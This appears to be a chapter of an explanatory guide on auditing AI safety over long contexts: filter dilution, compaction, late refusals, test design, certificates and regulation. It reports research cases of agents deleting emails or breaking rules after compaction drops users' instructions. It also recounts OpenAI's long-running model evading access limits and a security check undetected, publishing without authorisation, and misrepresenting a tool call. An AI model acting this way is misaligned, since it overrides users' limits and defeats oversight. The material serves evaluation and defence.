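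1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

A million tokens is about 1,465 chunks of 512 words. A filter that wrongly flags only one harmless chunk in 1,000 would still flag 77% of harmless inputs of that size. To keep false alarms at 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless chunk in 29,000. Chunking at 512 words is therefore a plausible remedy for a customer-service assistant with a 32,000-token limit, but not for a coding agent that fills its window, unless the filter is far more accurate than those in the study. Real files may also cause more false alarms than the study found, because Chen and colleagues had already removed every Wikipedia passage that their screening filters flagged.

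Checking the input in chunks can't detect harm that arises only when distant passages are combined. In the contract reviewer's cases with conflicting annexes, for example, each chunk is harmless. This is a reason to keep the whole-input check as well, and not to expect either check to catch the inferred requests that most models handled badly.

Chen and colleagues also tried sharpening the filter's attention to give more weight to the likely harmful part. This needed at most 1.76 times the tokens and raised false alarms only to 21.9%, but the average gain over five test sets was 12.6 points, compared with 21.8 for chunking. It also requires access to the filter's internals, so an operator that rents its filter from a provider can't use this method.

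### The filter and the model together

The auditor should run the test cases through the model alone, the filter alone, and the two together, wherever the operator allows it. The combined results show what users experience, and the separate results show how much the model and the filter each contribute to it. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests at every length, and its filter misses 24% of harmful text in short inputs and 75% in long ones, as the average filter in *LongGuard* did. If the errors are independent, 1.2% of the requests get an unsafe answer past the filter at short lengths and about 3.8% at long ones, entirely because the filter misses more.

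The text a filter reads matters as much as how good the filter is. A filter that reads only the model's final answer avoids most of the dilution, because answers are short even when the context is long, but like the grader, it has to judge the answer without its document. A filter that reads only the newest message will miss examples that a user spread over the previous 40. The auditor should ask the operator which text goes into each check, whether anything truncates it, and what the software does when the filter times out or returns something unreadable. The auditor also needs the filter's logs, because a blocked message often looks like an ordinary refusal. Without them, an operator who later replaces the filter couldn't tell how much of the certified safety rate came from the old one.

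## Testing agents that run for hours or days

At each step, an agent's model reads its context and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the context, which the model reads again before choosing its next action. Most of what an agent reads late in a job therefore depends on its own earlier choices, and two runs of the same task soon have different contexts. An auditor can write a 400,000-token contract file in advance, but can't do the same for the context that a coding agent will have built up after six hours.

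### Why tokens no longer measure exposure

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists five things people mean when they call an agent's task long: the number of actions it needs, the number of separately checkable milestones, the depth of the chain of dependent stages, the running time, and the amount of history the model can see. These often differ. For example, one command can change hundreds of files, while a search for a single bug can take many steps. A safety audit that measures length only in tokens misses at least five kinds of exposure.

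| Measure | What a token count misses |
|---|---|
| Steps | Five hundred short commands can use fewer tokens than one long document, but each is another chance to do harm |
| Elapsed time | An agent that waits overnight uses almost no tokens, but files and permissions may have changed by morning |
| Tools | A read-only tool can return a million tokens and change nothing, while a ten-token command can delete a database |
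| Compactions | The context may hold 50,000 tokens after the agent has taken in several million |
| Memory | One line saved last week can affect everything the agent does this week |

A job with more steps is more likely to include a harmful one, even if the agent never gets worse. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a 16-step job has a 1.6% chance of including a harmful step. A job of 1,107 steps, the minimum among the busiest 1% of sessions in the coding data, has a 67% chance.

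To find out whether the agent also gets worse as it goes on, Peng and colleagues propose testing each stage separately, multiplying the success rates to predict how often a full run will succeed, and comparing the prediction with real full runs. An agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, ordinary accumulation of errors doesn't explain the gap. They measure the gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the observed rate, here about 1.4.

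An auditor can do the same with safety. If an agent completes each of ten stages without a harmful action 99% of the time, about 90% of full runs should be clean. If only 70% are, either the earlier work is making later steps less safe or the stage tests left something out, but the auditor can't determine which from this comparison.

### What compaction does to an instruction

The standard form of compaction works as follows.

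1. After each turn, the harness compares the size of the context with a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window.
2. When the context reaches the threshold, the harness asks a model, normally the one doing the work, to summarise the job so far.
3. The harness discards the old context and starts a new one, which contains the operator's system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The agent carries on, re-reading any files it needs.
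5. At the next compaction, the model summarises the first summary along with the newer work.

Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest which old client files to archive, and tells it to move nothing until they have approved the list. The first summary might record that the user wants old client files archived and will look over the list. The second might record that the agent has found 140 files and moved none, and that the next step is to move them. Both summaries describe the work reasonably well, but the first makes approval sound optional and the second omits it. The agent can no longer read the original message.

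*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a failure of this kind after a user reported that an agent had deleted her emails without asking. The researchers told an agent based on GPT-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens and a message that only asked it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of them.

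The instruction was missing from 75 of the summaries, and the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%) of those sessions. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. So finding the instruction in the summary doesn't prove that the agent will follow it.

### How often summaries lose the rules

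In a larger set of tests by Wang and colleagues, the compaction methods kept an average of 17% of the users' standing instructions. That figure is probably too pessimistic for current products, because most of the models that wrote the summaries were small open ones, two of the methods didn't use a language model to write a summary, and many of the test contexts were separate conversations on similar subjects joined together, not one continuous session. On one set of agent records, about 90% of instructions survived in 10,000-token contexts, but far fewer survived in 100,000-token contexts.

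Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on jobs that took hours. One job was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. Although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

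These averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The study doesn't show that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. Users had given 269 instructions before a compaction, and the summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building by reading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. An operator may therefore not notice the loss from the agent's task performance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well on their tasks whether they compacted often or rarely.

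In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, compacted the history once, and then made a request that broke the rule. No model broke the rule while it was in view, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing personal data. A standard refusal test repeated after compaction would therefore miss most of the increase, because it tests for harms that safety training already covers.

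Chen's histories were short and the summaries very brief, which raises the violation rates. Models broke the rule 28% of the time when summaries were limited to 15 words and 7% when the limit was 300. But the rate also rose with repeated compaction, from zero to 78% after four rounds.

Chen's results also suggest how operators can keep rules from being lost in compaction. Rules survived in a system message that the harness preserved, but not in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output. Pinning, Chen's term for keeping a copy of the rules outside the summary and adding it back after every compaction, reduced violations to zero. It used about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of the permitted requests used as benign controls. A similar method from Wang and colleagues, in which a small model collects instructions as the user gives them, preserved more than 90% of those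 instructions.

Which model writes the summary also matters. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who switches to a cheaper summarising model or adopts a new kind of memory has changed the system that the auditor tested. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in its coding product that keeps notes across context windows and lets the model search earlier windows. This may well preserve more instructions, but the agent has to look for any rule that isn't in its notes, and the auditor has to test whether it does.

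### Refusals that come too late

Suppose someone asks an agent to collect customers' details and send them to an outside address. The agent queries the database, saves the results in a shared folder, then declines to send them. A grader who reads only the last message will record a refusal, even though the details are now in a folder that other people can open.

In their filler study, Hadeliya and colleagues distinguish immediate refusals from late ones, which come after at least one tool call. They suggest that many early steps look harmless, so a model might run a search and refuse only when it has to publish the result. Late refusals were a small share of the total. AgentHarm scores refusals and completed work separately, so the same run can count as a refusal and still have a harm score above zero.

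Hadeliya and colleagues expect a safe model to refuse immediately, but that is too strict when the harm isn't visible in the request. The agent that has to notice a pregnant client's hot-tub booking can't do so until it has read both pages. The auditor should therefore separate actions that only gather information from actions that change something or pass information on, and record four things for every run:

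- the first harmful or unauthorised action, if there was one;
- whether the agent stopped, and after how many steps;
- what remained changed or exposed when it stopped;
- whether it told the user what it had already done.

Stopping can also do harm, for example when an agent refuses halfway through moving a database and leaves customers' records split between two systems. Scoring the whole sequence of actions catches this, as well as cases where every action looks acceptable but the combined result is not.

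Where possible, the auditor should score actions with fixed checks, such as whether an email went to an outside address or a protected file changed. Chen did this, which avoids relying on graders that miss dangerous actions in long transcripts.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this kind in a model OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods, to which some staff had monitored access. Earlier models returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, it spent about an hour getting around limits on outside access and then published its results somewhere the user had not authorised. In another, it got past a security check through a series of steps designed to avoid detection.

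OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The hour matters to an auditor because a 30-minute test would have ended before the breach.

OpenAI paused access. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

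OpenAI did not disclose how many failures it saw, how many runs they came from, how long the pause lasted, how large the replay was or how the model scored on the new evaluations. So an outside reader can't work out a failure rate before or after the changes. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. One case it rated low-severity was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. An auditor might reasonably rate a near miss like that as more severe.

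### A procedure for the auditor

Full-length runs come closest to real use. The auditor gives the agent complete jobs in a copy of its working environment, with the real harness, tools and permissions but invented data and no access to outside systems. The jobs should last as long as the longest sessions in the logs, and some should include an obstacle that the agent can't get past without breaking a rule.

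Short test runs miss failures that take time to appear. In a storytelling experiment reported in *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a ten-step test would have missed 37% of the first contradictions that one group of models produced within 20 steps, and 56% of those from a group of frontier models. The experiment measured consistency, not safety, but short safety tests also miss late failures.

The audit has to run the agent in the product's own harness, the software that manages the agent as it works. *EdgeBench* (2026) found that in 12-hour runs, agents often did better when the harness kept a goal active or restarted them with a file of notes. A test harness that lets the agent give up early would make the agent look safer than it is.

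**Tests from saved states** start in the middle of a job. During a full run, the auditor saves the context, files, memory, permissions and remaining budget at several points, and later restarts the agent from each point with a new request. The auditor can then run many trials at hour five without repeating the first four hours.

The saved state should come from the agent's own work. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. A test that always starts from a correct version would miss that drop. They advise declaring exactly what the agent receives at each restart, because a fresh context or a restated goal makes it a different test.

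A model may also notice that somebody else wrote its earlier turns. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models records of serious misbehaviour to continue and then asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of cases. That test had no genuine records for comparison, and in other tests, hidden formatting added by the testing software gave models a clue. An auditor who reuses saved states from an older model may therefore be measuring how the new model reacts to another model's work. After a model update, the auditor should record new states and check that saving and reloading them leaves no traces in the text.

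OpenAI has shown how to make restarts realistic without changing live systems. To forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as an internal coding agent, it used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 and had another model imitate the tools' replies. When the imitating model also had the original record, the code from that time, a store of past replies and read-only access to some systems, a judge could hardly tell the simulated runs from real ones. Outside evaluators generally can't get such records, so an independent auditor needs the operator's cooperation or has to run the agent from the beginning to produce states to restart from.

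**Checks before and after each compaction** show whether the rules survive. The auditor lists every standing rule, including those that users give during the job, and saves the state just before the harness compacts. The auditor then sends the same rule-breaking request to four copies of the agent:

1. one with the full context, before compaction;
2. one with the summary in place of the context;
3. one with the summary and the rule added back by hand;
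4. one with the rule removed altogether.

If only the first and third copies follow the rule, the summary dropped it. If the third copy, which has the rule restored, also breaks it, restoring the rule isn't enough. If the fourth copy, which lacks the rule, also declines the request, the model would have refused anyway, so that request can't be used to test whether the rule survived. Sending each copy a permitted request provides the benign control. The auditor should also read the summary, mark each rule as kept, altered or missing, and repeat the check after several compactions.

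The costs below use the earlier rates of $5 per million new input tokens and $0.50 per million re-read tokens. They exclude output, people's time and building the environment, which may be the largest cost for full runs.

| Method | Example | Input cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length runs | 30 runs of 1,000 steps, with an average context of 500,000 tokens | About $7,500 | Few trials; failures that the chosen jobs don't provoke; slow changes over days |
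| Saved states | 300 restarts of 16 steps each, from a nearly full window | About $3,600 | Paths that the saved runs never took; clues that the history isn't the model's own |
| Compaction checks | 300 contexts of 950,000 tokens, each summarised once and probed before and after | About $1,700 | Failures with causes other than lost rules; rules that nobody listed |

If 30 full runs produce no harmful action, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per run is about 9.5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 such runs and cost about $75,000. Restarts give more trials for the money, but 300 restarts from ten saved runs still cover only ten histories. A sensible audit starts with a few full runs to collect states and summaries, then spends most of the remaining budget on restarts from the points where something went wrong. A second set of full runs then tests the final configuration.

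### Whether any set of tests is enough

OpenAI concludes from its experience that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," and argues that developers therefore have to combine testing with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. The failures in its long-running model support this, since the company had tests and still learned of the problem from use.

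The best defence of testing before release is that the set of tests can be expanded. OpenAI's replay method increases coverage by running more real contexts, so no one has to imagine each failure in advance. OpenAI says the method would have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour it found in the ChatGPT releases it studied, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. The tests that missed those failures may also have been too short. OpenAI describes the general problem as one of evaluations designed for models that work over shorter periods, and it found that improving results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

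Learning from deployment also means that mistakes can have effects before developers correct them. By the time OpenAI withdrew the unauthorised publication, other people had seen the results and were using them in their own work.

That reply justifies longer and more realistic tests, but monitoring is still needed. The replay method mostly regenerates one response at a time from past traffic, so it can't fully show what a more persistent model will do after an hour of failed attempts that no earlier model made. Tests built from incidents have a similar limit. After an incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in the live product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. These results are good evidence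 about that kind of failure but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has yet seen. The auditor therefore has reason to make monitoring a condition of certifying long-running agents.

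## Writing the certificate and the conditions that end it

By the end of testing, the auditor knows how often the system failed at each length and with each kind of content. A buyer or insurer who relies on the certificate has to work out whether their own use falls inside what the auditor tested. They can't tell this from a headline percentage, so they need the coverage statement, which lists the lengths, contents and settings tested.

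### The fields of a coverage statement

| Field | What the auditor records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, reasoning effort, operator's instructions, tools | A buyer applies a result from high effort to a product that runs at low effort |
| Input limit | The longest input the server accepts, and how the auditor checked it | A buyer assumes the advertised context window |
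| Lengths | Every length in tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer | "Long documents" could mean 7,000 tokens or 400,000 |
| Content and placement | Kinds of request, source of the surrounding text, position of the request | A buyer applies a result on novels to contracts |
| Writers | Who can add text to each part of the context, and how much | Nobody notices that a stranger can reach the model |
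| Filters | The text each filter reads, and what happens when it times out | The operator replaces a filter that was doing most of the work |
| Compaction and memory | The threshold, the summarising model, and what carries over between sessions | A rule that held in testing disappears on the second day of a job |
| Results | Trials, failures and upper bound for each condition, with the counting rule, the grader's error rates and the benign controls | One pooled percentage hides a length that fails |
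| Attempts | Every earlier submission and its result | A system passes on its fifth try and looks as if it passed on its first |
| Gaps | Conditions that users can reach and the auditor didn't test | Readers take silence as a pass |

The auditor should mark each entry on the certificate as checked or as taken on the operator's word. An outside auditor can confirm an input limit by sending over-long inputs, but often can't confirm which model version a product uses.

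The last field, which lists untested conditions, takes the most judgement because the list could go on indefinitely. A workable rule is to include a condition if somebody can reach it today and there is some evidence that it changes behaviour. A million-token input doesn't belong on the list for a product that rejects inputs above 32,000 tokens.

### Results for the contract reviewer

All the results in this example are invented. Before testing, the auditor and the law firm agree on a standard. At every certified length, the auditor must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of cases of each kind fail, and the reviewer must handle at least 90% of the harmless versions correctly.

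The auditor adds lengths of 3,000, 25,000 and 70,000 tokens to the original three. At each of the six lengths, the auditor uses 300 different deal files, each in three versions, one with an open improper request, one with conflicting clauses and one with a planted passage. With the harmless versions included, the model reads about 1.25 billion tokens, which costs about $6,300 at $5 per million.

| Length in tokens | Open requests: failures in 300 | Conflicting clauses: failures in 300 | Planted passages: failures in 300 | Harmless versions handled correctly |
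|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 25,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| 70,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 97% |
| 190,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 400,000 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 91% |

After correction for 18 conditions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.9% for a condition with no failures, 2.7% with one and 3.3% with two, so a condition passes with at most one failure. The reviewer meets the standard in every condition except planted passages at 400,000 tokens, where the bound is 9.1%. The failure rate pooled over all 5,400 harmful cases is only 0.33%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the reviewer as 99.7% safe.

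### What the auditor does about the length that fails

Lowering the limit is the quickest fix. If the server rejects anything above 190,000 tokens, the other party can no longer reach the length at which the reviewer fails on planted passages. But staff will split the firm's largest deals into several uploads, and if each upload starts with an empty context, the reviewer can't detect contradictions between clauses in different uploads. If the firm wants a higher limit, the auditor can test an intermediate length of about 276,000 tokens.

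**Adding a safeguard** lets the product keep accepting large files. The obvious one is a filter that reads the file in chunks, and a 400,000-token file makes about 586 chunks of 512 words. If the filter flags one harmless chunk in 1,000, it will flag 44% of harmless files of that size. A product that blocked all of those uploads would be useless for big deals. If it showed the flagged chunks to a lawyer instead, the average harmless file would produce only 0.6 false alarms, each of which takes a couple of minutes to read.

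The auditor then has to retest planted passages at 400,000 tokens with 300 new files, because the filter's developer will have tuned it on the 14 known failures. Reading those files and their harmless versions costs about $1,200. The auditor also has to check the shorter lengths for false alarms, and the certificate has to list both attempts.

The auditor should withhold the certificate when neither fix works. If the 14 failures had come at 9,000 tokens, the firm would have had to set the limit below the length of half its jobs. The auditor should also withhold the certificate if the firm insists on 400,000 tokens and the reviewer fails again with the filter in place.

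In this example the firm accepts the lower limit, and the auditor issues the following statement.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | English-language supplier agreements and their annexes, up to 190,000 tokens (about 285 pages) |
| Model and settings | Version dated 3 September 2026, medium reasoning effort, no tools (operator's word) |
| Input limit | 190,000 tokens, including instructions and question (checked through the web page and the API) |
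| Lengths | Passed at 3,000, 9,000, 25,000, 70,000 and 190,000 tokens; failed at 400,000 |
| Content and placement | Annexes from closed deals and public filings; question after the files; planted passages of 2,000 tokens halfway through, the worst position in the screening runs |
| Writers | Staff write the question and choose the files; the other party can write anything in the files |
| Filters | One filter reads the whole file; a timeout blocks the upload (operator's word) |
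| Compaction and memory | None; every upload starts empty (checked) |
| Results | At most one failure in 300 per condition at the certified lengths, so every failure rate is below 2.7% with 95% confidence; one try per case; people labelled every answer |
| Attempts | First submission |
| Gaps | Scanned documents; other languages; conflicts between clauses in separate uploads; repeated tries at the same request; hostile passages longer than 2,000 tokens |

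The 2.7% still uses the correction for 18 conditions, although only 15 remain, because the auditor dropped the 400,000-token length after seeing its results.

The last gap is the most serious because the other party could fill whole annexes with text meant to influence the review, and many-shot manipulation gets stronger with more text. A firm that negotiates against hostile parties should pay for a test of this before it relies on the certificate.

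### Changes that end the certificate

A certificate covers one configuration, so it should list the changes that end it and say how the operator will notice each one.

| Change | How monitoring detects it | What the auditor tests again |
|---|---|---|
| Larger window or input limit | A daily harmless input one token over the limit, through every route; an answer instead of a rejection raises the alarm | Lengths from the old limit to the new one |
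| New model version | A log of the version name that the provider returns with each answer, plus regular test cases | Everything |
| Changed compaction or memory | A comparison of the live settings with the certified ones at each software release; for this reviewer, any text carried over from an earlier upload | Whether rules survive, and behaviour after several compactions |
| New tools | A fingerprint of the tool list, meaning a short code that changes whenever the list does | Who can now write into the context, and cases in which the tool returns hostile text |
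| Changed filter | A fingerprint of the filter's settings, plus its weekly block rate | The filter alone, then the filter and the model together |
| Usage beyond the tested range | Monthly counts of input lengths, languages, file types and rejected uploads | The conditions that people have started to use |

Most of these are the operator's own decisions, and an automatic comparison of settings catches them. But a model provider can change the model behind a name without telling the operator, so the operator should also run test cases regularly. Running 100 new planted-passage cases at 190,000 tokens costs $95. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the run has a 99% chance of showing at least one failure, but if it rises to only 1%, the chance is 63%. A weekly run can therefore catch a sharp rise in failures, but the operator has to pool several weeks of results to detect a slow one. The certificate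 should also end on the day the provider retires the certified version, so the operator needs to book the next audit before then.

An enforced limit keeps input lengths within the tested range, but the content can still change. If the firm buys a German company, its lawyers will start to upload German contracts, which the certificate doesn't cover. Rejected uploads are worth counting too. If staff upload 2,000 files a month and 1% are over the limit, the server should reject about 20. It would reject 30 or more by chance in only about 2% of months, so a month like that suggests that files are getting longer and that somebody will soon ask for a higher limit.

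If no limit on context length is enforced, the operator has to track the share of use above the longest tested length, and the certificate should state the share at which it lapses. If ordinary use fails 0.5% of the time and the certificate requires a failure rate below 2%, about 1.5% of use can be above the tested length, even if all of that use fails. This margin applies only when use drifts past the tested length by accident. If outsiders can write into the context, a single reachable untested length is enough to end the certificate.

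An incident should suspend the certificate until the auditor knows the cause. OpenAI did much the same in 2026, replaying its long-running model's failures before restoring access. It made its first safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. Under a certificate, each round of tuning would count as a change to the filter.

OpenAI also cautions that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour. If an unfixed agent misbehaves in 30% of replays, a single replay will be clean 70% of the time, but ten replays will all be clean less than 3% of the time.

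### What developers publish

Developers' safety reports are the closest thing to a coverage statement that most buyers will see. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model gave disallowed help in 1.0% of "long-horizon jailbreaks", a suite that combines multi-turn attacks, including ones that escalate gradually, with long-running malicious tasks. xAI doesn't give the number of turns, tokens or attempts.

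The number of attempts matters even for a rate this low. A result that rounds to 1.0% could come from one success in 96 attempts, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.8%, or from ten in 1,000, which gives 1.7%. xAI reports no figure for the earlier Grok 4.5 on this suite, so a reader can't tell whether long attacks have become harder. The new model did better on one of the card's two other attack suites (0.04%, down from 0.73%) and worse on the other (3.9%, up from 1.5%).

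xAI's card covers other fields of the certificate better. xAI states that its results are for the final deployed version unless it notes otherwise, and it gives the reasoning effort. It also rules out autonomous high-stakes decisions in law, medicine and finance without human oversight and expert validation. A company building a contract reviewer on Grok 4.6 would have to copy that restriction into its own certificate. But xAI adds its input filters only "on some deployment surfaces", and customers can reach the model through an API, a coding agent, the editor Cursor, Office add-ins and several resellers, so a reader who uses one of these can't tell whether the 1.0% was measured with the same filters. xAI does describe length when it covers ability, reporting that one coding benchmark can require millions of tokens and runs of several hours.

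The gap between tested and deployed settings also appears in xAI's other cards. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a model that customers can run as a single agent or as several working together, but xAI evaluated it as a single agent unless stated otherwise. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports refusals on single-turn requests, using the same set as the Grok 4 Fast card. That set couldn't have revealed the drop in Grok 4 Fast's refusals that Hadeliya and colleagues found as they added filler.

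OpenAI has come closest to endorsing a length requirement. After its long-running model misbehaved, the company wrote that evaluations should reflect the "horizon length" of real use. But when it reported gains on long conversations in May 2026, it did not say how long the conversations were.

Developers have a reason to withhold some audit details, since attackers could use a published list of the lengths at which a model fails. This risk is a good reason to keep test content private and to lower a limit before announcing why. The lengths that passed, the number of trials and the settings would help an attacker very little, so the case for withholding them is weak.

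### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring tests at realistic context lengths, though it doesn't mention length. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of a system's intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Before putting the system on the market, they must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, and ensure that it performs consistently for that purpose. An upper bound on the failure rate, agreed before the test, fits the threshold requirement well.

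The European Commission's *Article 3* makes it harder for a provider to avoid testing long inputs by describing its product vaguely, because it defines the intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, as described in sales material as well as in the instructions. A vendor that advertises 400,000-token deal files has arguably made them part of the intended purpose, and tests on 40-token prompts can't show consistent performance on files that long. A provider could reply that the law leaves the choice of tests to it, and Article 9 doesn't settle the point.

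The same definitions help determine when a certificate ends. They describe a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An auditor can apply this idea by listing planned changes in the certificate, such as an increase from 190,000 to 276,000 tokens, and testing them in advance.

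None of these duties applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The European Parliament (2026) adopted that law in June. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A tool that reviews supplier agreements for a company's own lawyers probably falls outside both groups.

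Another part of the AI Act, Annex XII, does mention length. It lists what developers of general-purpose models must tell the companies that build on them, including the maximum size of inputs, with the context window as an example. Developers must therefore disclose the window, but the annex doesn't require them to test the model at different lengths within it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show compliance, sets no test lengths either. It does ask signatories with the most capable models to match their evaluations to the expected use, including tools. It also asks them to state the conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which is close to a list of conditions that would end a certificate.

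From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes this requirement as unique among US states. The legislature passed the act as Senate Bill 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

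The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, and mainly whether it has published and followed its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its sections on frameworks, transparency reports and audits don't mention input length. A developer that ran every safety test on short prompts could pass the audit if its framework required nothing more.

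Two provisions of the Act could still lead auditors or developers to address context length. The audit report must describe its methodology, and the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary, so an auditor could ask for the tested lengths and include them in the report. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so if a standards body published a rule on test lengths, developers would have to address it. The Act's independence rules are worth copying into any certificate. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

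No widely used standard yet sets the context lengths an audit must cover. The *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. It asks organisations to measure performance under conditions similar to deployment and to document how far results generalise beyond the conditions of development, which describes a coverage statement in general terms. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that certification bodies use for AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a company can be certified under it without anyone having tested its model at 400,000 tokens.

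### How the comparison with automated vehicles holds up

Regulators already certify one kind of AI system, the automated vehicle, for limited conditions. Each vehicle has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself, such as road types, speeds, weather and areas. The UN's regulation on automated lane-keeping originally allowed the system to drive at up to 60 km/h, on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added requirements for the higher speeds. California's rules for driverless cars, adopted in 2018, require the manufacturer to declare the domain and certify that the car can't drive itself outside it.

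An input limit works the same way. The operator declares a range, the server enforces it, and a wider range needs new evidence. Language models are easier to certify in one respect, because a server can reject a file that is too long, while a car that leaves its domain at speed still has to stop safely or hand over to a driver. But an agent that reaches its limit halfway through moving a database, much like the car, has to stop safely or hand over to a person.

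A car can measure its speed and location and often detect rain, and a server can count tokens just as reliably. The comparison fails for content, because no instrument measures whether a 190,000-token file contains a planted passage. The nearest equivalent is a safety filter, and the filters that Chen and colleagues tested got much worse at finding harmful text as inputs grew.

The other party to a contract can also seek out the conditions in which an AI system performs worst, which bad weather doesn't do to a car. A car's mileage record is therefore strong evidence of its future safety, but a system under attack has no equivalent record.

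A vehicle maker also has more control over its software than the law firm does. It usually decides when its cars get new driving software and can test an update before releasing it. The law firm rents its model from a developer that decides when to retire the certified version, and the certificate ends at that point even if the firm isn't ready.
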